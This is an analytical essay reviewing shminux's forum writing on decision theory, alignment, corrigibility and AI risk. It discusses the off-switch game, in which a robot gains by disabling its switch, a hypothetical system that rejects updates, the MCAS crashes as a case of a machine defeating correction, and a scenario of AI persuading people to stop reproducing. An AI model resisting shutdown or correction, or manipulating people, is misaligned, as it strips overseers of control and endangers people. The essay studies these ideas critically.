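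He had just told the same commenter that both values of a digit of pi remained possible worlds for him until he looked the digit up. That makes it hard for him to reply that the digit, unlike a coin, was never going to turn out otherwise. If both worlds are possible, a person who hasn't looked should count both and favour being someone who pays. There is also a good case for counting the worlds after looking, since the $100 is real and the $10,000 will never come. Listing the possible worlds doesn't settle whether to count them before or after looking.

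### Making the list

The commenter thought the general difficulty was listing the possible worlds in the first place. The puzzles more or less spell them out, but nobody has a formal procedure for getting from a description of someone's actual situation to the right list. The commenter also said that the method, if it is a decision theory, is a variant of updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before any evidence comes in. shminux had noticed the resemblance himself.

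Impossible worlds show why this is hard. To reason about a digit of pi that you already know, you have to imagine arithmetic turning out differently. shminux saw no problem with that, because he considers possible worlds to be in the observer's mind. The commenter replied that adding 1 + 1 = 3 to ordinary arithmetic lets you prove by different routes that 2 is 3 and that 2 is 4, so what such a world contains depends on which inference you make first. shminux granted that the usual axioms would then let one prove all numbers equal, but he suggested that 1 + 1 = 3 might still describe a world where every couple needs a chaperone.

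The commenter also described a game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. If their choices are x₁ and x₂, the first player gets 9x₂ − x₁ and the second gets 10x₁ − x₂. If both decide by listing worlds, the first has to work out what the second will do, which depends on what the second expects of the first, and so on forever. shminux answered that listing worlds does not require simulating anyone. There are four, in which the first and second players get (0, 0), (9, −1), (−1, 10) and (8, 9). But he added that to assign them probabilities "we need to discover more about the players", and a player who is still deciding may have no way to do that.

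He then recommended the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own, and supposed that the players would choose partly at random. But a player in this game always scores one point less by choosing 1 than by choosing 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get nothing, although they would get 8 and 9 if both chose 1. His advice to the twins was to cooperate, and his list of four worlds contains no reason for these players to do otherwise.

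### A predictor that punishes world-counters

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory wins in every situation. They imagine someone who has a copy of a woman called Fiona and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, though others might not. They consider this unfair to her but have no exact definition of fairness. shminux claimed that listing worlds avoids the problem. He described a predictor that in one case pays $100 to people who don't use a particular decision theory, and in another pays only those who do. A person who uses whichever theory is rewarded will win both times.

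He challenged readers to find a predictor that could beat such a person, and the user dxu proposed one. In simplified form, Omega predicts which of two buttons a world-counter will press and offers $1,000,000 to anyone who presses the other. The world-counter never gets the money, while someone who presses at random gets it half the time. Another user added that someone who always does the opposite of the world-counter gets it every time.

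shminux replied that a world where the world-counter wins was never possible, and that his challenge covered only worlds that every agent sees as possible. This gives up the immunity he had claimed, because a hostile predictor can always make the good worlds impossible for its victim. But it is no special defect of world-counting, since a predictor can punish the users of any method. One reader compared the scenario to Omega punching someone in the face, which tells us nothing about how that person should make decisions.

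### Whether it is advice

A commenter had asked how to list the worlds, and shminux finally replied, "I am not proposing a decision theory." He said that a decision theory would require people to have freedom of choice, and that he was only observing what utility each possible world has for a given observer. The commenter acknowledged misreading him as recommending a way to make decisions.

The misunderstanding was reasonable, because shminux says in the post that his model "lets us make better decisions" and that the twins would probably be smart enough to cooperate after reading it. One commenter objected that a method can be a decision theory even if its author doesn't call it one. shminux acknowledges the irony and says that "making a decision" is just a more comfortable name for learning which world is actual. That may remove the contradiction in his wording, but someone who wants to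 decide better still needs to know which worlds to list and when to start.

Two posts from 2025 link to shminux's and make more limited use of his account. *Are agent-action-dependent beliefs underdetermined by external reality?* is about beliefs such as "I will go to the beach this evening", which some people say are true or false depending on what the believer decides to believe. The post notes that if deciding is learning, this belief is just like "it will rain this evening". But it allows that shminux's account may be too radical to accept, and argues without it that the belief can turn out false like any other, since a tsunami could close the beach, or the believer could catch a cold or not feel like going.

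*A philosophical kernel biting analytic bullets* is closer to his approach. Its author doubts that there is generally a fact about which action best serves an agent's goal, and prefers to predict from the outside who will succeed. For example, some people do better in business than others, and their success correlates with how they make decisions. The author cites shminux's post as a related analysis, but does not assume that such predictions can guide the person deciding.

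## Alignment, corrigibility and how AI might end humanity

shminux regards a machine's goals as part of an observer's description, and he also doubts that there is a coherent set of right goals to give it. In a quick take, he again shared a *Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal* comic that, he wrote, explains why alignment "is not a coherent idea". He argued that humans descend from territorial apes who fought over status, mates and resources while keeping their own tribe competitive with others, so somebody would have to fix humans first. Otherwise, a machine that adopted everyone's wishes would also adopt their conflicts.

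He thinks the trouble also exists within a single person. When a researcher asked how the brain keeps itself aligned with its values, Shmi objected that it doesn't. He said a person's values are at best independent of one another and often contradictory, and that their apparent coherence is a rationalisation. Jacy Reese Anthis replied that if a brain combines its conflicting drives well enough to avoid madness or paralysis, it already meets the standard many alignment researchers set. Anthis gave the example of filling a container with water, which people do without incident, whereas Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia* enchants a broom to do it and causes a flood.

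Much work on alignment aims for an AI that does its task and stops when it should, more than for one that captures human values. Another forum user distinguishes between aiming an AI at human values, at what its users currently want, and at one bounded technical task. Only the first requires human values to be consistent with one another. An engineer who wants a tank filled and the pump stopped can judge the result without settling moral disputes with the neighbours. Human conflict still matters when deciding whose orders the AI should follow, because an obedient AI could help one group crush another. This is an objection to relying on obedience, but it doesn't make obedience incoherent.

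shminux seems to have seen that some problem would remain. In an exchange with the researcher Gordon Seidoh Worley, he called it a real possibility that someone would prove a self-consistent definition of human preferences impossible, and said that people would then have to work out what to do. Worley rated the risk of impossibility as quite high. In that case, Worley would treat safety as a matter of avoiding catastrophe and ruling out designs that clearly fail.

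That aim is more modest, but it still requires specifying what counts as a catastrophe. shminux and Worley had discussed Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it. If a city pays for rat tails as proof of extermination, people may start breeding rats. shminux thought looking for functions that behave as expected even under extreme optimisation was promising and asked for a toy example, but Worley didn't have one. Still, people who disagree about how to live can mostly agree that they don't want everyone to die, so much of shminux's objection doesn't apply to avoiding catastrophe.

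### The Boeing 737 MAX

Corrigibility doesn't require agreement about values either, since a machine only has to let people correct it. shminux's example of an incorrigible system is MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. Two of these aircraft crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people. Soon after the second crash, shminux wrote that one could think of MCAS, "if reaching a bit", as a specialised AI that fought its pilots for control.

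Boeing added MCAS to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too large while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column, but it could start again about five seconds after the pilot released them. On both flights, a sensor falsely reported a very high angle, so the cycle repeated.

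The reports by the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigators support much of shminux's account. He correctly wrote that pulling the nose up by hand did not disengage MCAS, whereas braking disengages a car's cruise control. On earlier 737s, pulling back far enough on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing bypassed that safeguard for MCAS. He was also right that Boeing had not trained pilots to deal with MCAS.

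But he was wrong about the off switch. He wrote that the pilots had to disengage the autopilot, whereas MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off. The pilots could stop MCAS with two cutout switches between their seats, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor and left them to turn a wheel by hand. An existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser included these switches. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft, used the switches and landed safely. On the fatal flight, the captain countered MCAS with the trim switches more than twenty times, but the crew did not use the cutout switches. The Ethiopian crew did, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the wheel by hand. The flight data indicate that they reconnected the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

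MCAS had a working off switch and did nothing to prevent its use. shminux took his definition of corrigibility from a paper that requires a system to at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. He conceded that the definition mentions programmers rather than pilots, and that MCAS would probably not resist a software update. Boeing did rewrite the software, which now compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

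*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes what was missing from the original. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 points to the human and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the human knows which case holds and will stop a harmful action, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 points gains nothing by waiting, and if it thinks the human might stop the action by mistake, the robot does better to disable the switch.

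MCAS calculated none of this. But it relied entirely on one sensor and never used a pilot's repeated corrections as evidence that the sensor was wrong. The analogy therefore shows that a very simple control loop can defeat human correction without any wish to survive or any concept of a pilot. It doesn't show whether a more capable system would foresee a shutdown and act to prevent it, which is what most worries people who study corrigibility.

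shminux imagined a step in that direction, a safety-critical system that checks each software update and rejects any new algorithm it finds unacceptable. He called this a "mini-Skynet", after the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. Many devices do check their updates, but they usually check who issued the software, and don't judge what it will do.

A machine that is easy to correct can also be dangerous. When shminux offered MCAS as an example of incorrigibility in a later discussion, another user responded with Aeroflot Flight 593, which crashed in 1994. A pilot had let his son sit at the controls, believing that the autopilot was flying the plane. The boy's pressure on the controls partly disconnected the autopilot, and the crew didn't notice in time. shminux replied that the designers had reasonably assumed pilots would be trained and sober, but the other user thought safety systems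 should be foolproof. The two cases show that a designer has to decide whose input should count as a correction and how readily the machine should yield to it.

A later LessWrong post uses the same aircraft to argue that an *aligned* system has already killed people. It adopts a common definition of an aligned AI, one that is genuinely trying to do what you want, and argues that MCAS did what its designers intended but received false information. This doesn't contradict shminux, since a system can serve its designers' purpose and still resist its operators. But "genuinely trying" is a strained description of a rule that moves the tail when a sensor reading gets too high. The post also says the crashes weren't exactly the designers' fault, but the Indonesian report lists Boeing's reliance on a single sensor and its mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond among the contributing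 factors.

One commenter objected that by this standard a car is an aligned system that kills people. Others preferred to separate a system's goal from how competently it pursues that goal. That distinction is more useful here, because engineers can use it to identify which part to repair. MCAS needed better information and a way to disengage, which a more benevolent goal would not have provided.

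### Persuaded out of existence

Shmi imagines looking back on a human extinction caused by AI. In one of the scenarios Shmi considers more likely, people realised "that living is not worth it, and just kind of stopped". They might have stopped having children, for example, over years or decades. Nobody noticed anything unusual, and there was no nanotechnology, plague or war.

The story starts from the claim that the human mind is "infinitely hackable" through what people see, hear and read. A person changed by a good book, a sermon or a talk with friends does not feel manipulated, and will insist that logic persuaded them. shminux gives as examples the Abrahamic religions, Yudkowsky's essays and his Harry Potter novel. He then supposes that better language models greatly expand the range of ideas in circulation, and that some of the new ideas make people who accept them lose the wish to live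 or to reproduce. These ideas spread as other ideas do, and no AI needs to have planned it.

Someone asked whether an AI would be the cause in that case. He answered that it could be intended, accidental or something else. His answer makes the scenario broader than the usual story of a machine seizing power, but also harder to test, because any fall in birth rates connected to AI could seem to confirm it.

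The best objection in the thread is that human minds are too diverse for this to happen by accident, since an idea that ruins one group will leave others unaffected. shminux granted that this was "a bit of a defense" but suspected that minds are similar enough for "at least a few universal hacks". Another user suggested that an AI could spend years working on each person separately with a message made for them. That would get around the diversity of minds, but it would no longer be an accident, because someone or something would have to pursue the goal. Several commenters added that an AI with that goal and skill would have faster methods, such as persuading a few people to release a sterilising germ or persuading the gullible to kill the wary.

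To cause extinction within decades, the hack would have to stop almost everyone from having children. If each generation were half the size of the one before, about as if every woman had one child, the population would take 23 generations, or more than six centuries, to fall from eight billion to below a thousand. Even a holdout of 1% would be about 80 million people. One commenter pointed out that people who ignore persuasive arguments against having children would be the ones who have them. Another replied that such selection takes generations and the collapse might happen within one, which is true only if there are hardly any holdouts to begin with.

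*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how hackable people are now. In its studies of 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions, a conversation moved people by 15.9 points on average compared with a control group, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the versions that made the most claims also made more false ones.

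These are large effects for conversations that typically lasted under ten minutes, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later among the people who were followed up. But they are a long way from "infinitely". Moving someone 16 points on a question of public policy is far easier than talking them out of wanting to live, and the small benefit of tailoring counts against the idea of a lethal message for each person. However, nobody in the study spent years with an AI companion, and later models may be more persuasive. A commenter thought the dangerous version would look like improved games, pornography and drugs, which already keep some people from doing much else. That seems more plausible than a fatal argument, because it can occupy people's time without convincing them of anything.

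### Certainty about an unpredictable future

shminux offers his own scenario as one possibility, and he is puzzled by people who are nearly sure of doom. In a quick take he wrote that he was still trying to reconcile two common beliefs. One is that we are entering a singularity, a period of change so fast that we can see less and less far ahead. The other is that a superintelligent AI will almost certainly kill everyone. The best answer he had seen compares the situation to a rising river: you know that it will overflow its banks but not where it will break through first.

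The river comparison shows that the two beliefs are consistent. Someone may be able to predict an outcome without predicting the route, as with the chess program that will beat you by moves you can't foresee. But we know what the chess program is built to achieve and which way water runs. The corresponding claim about AI is that nearly every goal a superintelligence might end up with would lead it to take resources that people need to survive. Someone who accepts this claim can be confident of doom while knowing few of the details. Without it, they have no comparable basis for confidence, and the river comparison illustrates the claim but gives no evidence for it.

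Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have deeper doubts than shminux. They think that predicting what AI systems will do is a more fundamental problem than aligning them, and that the prediction problem may have no solution. If it has none, they argue, nobody could predict the results of building AI as capable as humans, and people would have to rethink AI safety and its relation to politics. This would undermine confident predictions of good outcomes as well as of doom.

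Shminux was similarly confused in August 2024, when Yudkowsky argued against exchanging p(doom) numbers, which are people's stated probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Shminux didn't like them either, but he had thought that expressing odds and calculating expected values was the whole point of the Bayesian approach Yudkowsky teaches.

*Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces the full argument. Yudkowsky wants a probability of doom that depends on what people do. He adds that people with the same number may have very different models of the world, that forcing a vague intuition into a number can distort it, and that most people lack the training in calibration to give a meaningful number. He also thinks people now use the number socially, like an astrological sign. He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

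A calculation illustrates his first two points. One person thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone builds superintelligence and an 80% chance of disaster if they do. Another is sure that someone will build it and puts the chance of disaster at 20%. Both have a p(doom) of 20%, but the first has far more reason to support a ban. shminux's method of counting worlds needs the same detail, because an overall p(doom) mixes worlds where people act differently. So Yudkowsky's complaint fits expected-value reasoning quite well. A commenter told shminux much the same, saying that the laws of probability are there to check one's thinking and that one need not always calculate with them.

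Some people still defend asking for p(doom). One commenter under the post thought it perfectly reasonable to ask for the probability of an AI takeover, especially from someone with opinions as strong as Yudkowsky's, although that commenter mostly works with probabilities for particular situations. Another disliked the replacement Yudkowsky proposed because it doesn't specify whose policy is meant, and someone else could not tell whether a policy that left a 10% or a 1% risk would count as prevention. The host of a series of debates on AI risk defends p(doom) as a starting point, and found a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball much clearer once Tegmark had given a figure above 90% and Ball one below 0.1%.

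That example suggests that the number is good for finding large disagreements but poor at explaining them. It is even worse at explaining them if people use "doom" for different events. In *varieties of doom*, the author recalls sometimes giving a figure of 12% while feeling that the word conflated several ideas. "Doom" might include extinction, a takeover that leaves people alive, and the slow loss of the wish to have children, and someone could reasonably give each a different probability.

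### The cost of learning

shminux once had a reason to hope that superintelligence might be out of reach, which came from his experience of teaching and learning. In *Learning is (Asymptotically) Computationally Inefficient, Choose Your Exponents Wisely*, a speculative post for which he searched no literature, he conjectures that a subject gets exponentially harder the more of it you know. At first, progress is roughly proportional to effort. Later, each further step of the same size may take twice the effort of the one before. If that continued from the start, the twentieth step would take over 500,000 times as much effort as the first.

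The effort needed to learn more rises faster for some people than for others. If two learners' efforts grow as exp(Xn) and exp(Yn), where n is the amount learned, the ratio between them is exp((X − Y)n), which also grows exponentially. Suppose one person's effort doubles with each step and another's grows by half. After twenty steps, the first needs about 315 times as much effort as the second. shminux concluded that people without a gift for mathematics can't make up for it with hard work, and he discouraged them from attempting technical alignment research.

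His readers were not convinced. One pointed to a page listing several shapes of learning curve, some with plateaus followed by breakthroughs. Another had found that mathematics as a whole gets easier the more one knows, and thought the claim depends on how narrowly one defines the subject. This is a serious problem for the conjecture, because shminux never says how to measure an "amount" learned. If the unit is a theorem, a general method that yields fifty theorems at once makes the later ones easy to learn.

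He later applied the conjecture to AI. If the size and power consumption of models had to grow exponentially with intelligence, he suggested, that might give some optimism "that we are not all gonna die". Then he looked at benchmark results and revised it. Judging by his reference to the last three years of progress, this was around 2025. Capability now seemed to him to grow roughly as the fourth root of model size:

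capability ∝ size^(1/4)

Doubling capability therefore takes a model 2⁴, or 16, times as large. That is a large increase, but much less of a barrier than the exponential growth in size he originally conjectured. If developers make models ten times larger at regular intervals, the fourth-root law multiplies capability by about 1.8 each time, so the gains keep growing. Under his original conjecture, capability would go up by the same fixed amount each time.

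Even the milder law limits only what developers gain from making models larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year. If the horizon were the measure of capability, the fourth-root law would require models to become about ten thousand times larger every year. They haven't, so either developers have found other sources of improvement or this isn't the kind of capability shminux had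 in mind, and either possibility leaves little of the hope.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* gives another reason to doubt the general argument that heavy computing requirements will keep AI weak. A small advantage in intelligence can bring disproportionately large gains, so an AI doesn't need to be twice as clever as its rivals to beat them. For example, an investor who is right slightly more often than everyone else can end up with most of the money.

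shminux had also doubted that language models would lead to human-level general intelligence. He described them as interpolating between rules they have already met, though he granted that they extrapolate from data. He thought that comparing them with people might help separate "true creativity" from interpolation. The mathematics of 2026 puts that description to the test. As Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", in words that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The LessWrong user djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December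 2026), ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

If finding the proof counts as interpolation because every step follows established rules of logic, then being limited to interpolation is no longer a reason to expect language models to fall short of people. Human mathematicians follow the same rules, and they had failed to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

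His optimism about what these models can do has held up better, with one exception. Alongside his doubts about general intelligence, he predicted that they would replace nearly all the software between a person and the hardware, and make programming languages unnecessary. AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, but it still uses programming languages to do so. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis arrived as 17 million lines of Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). They could check the proof without trusting the model, whereas an AI that turned requests directly into actions would leave people nothing comparable to check.
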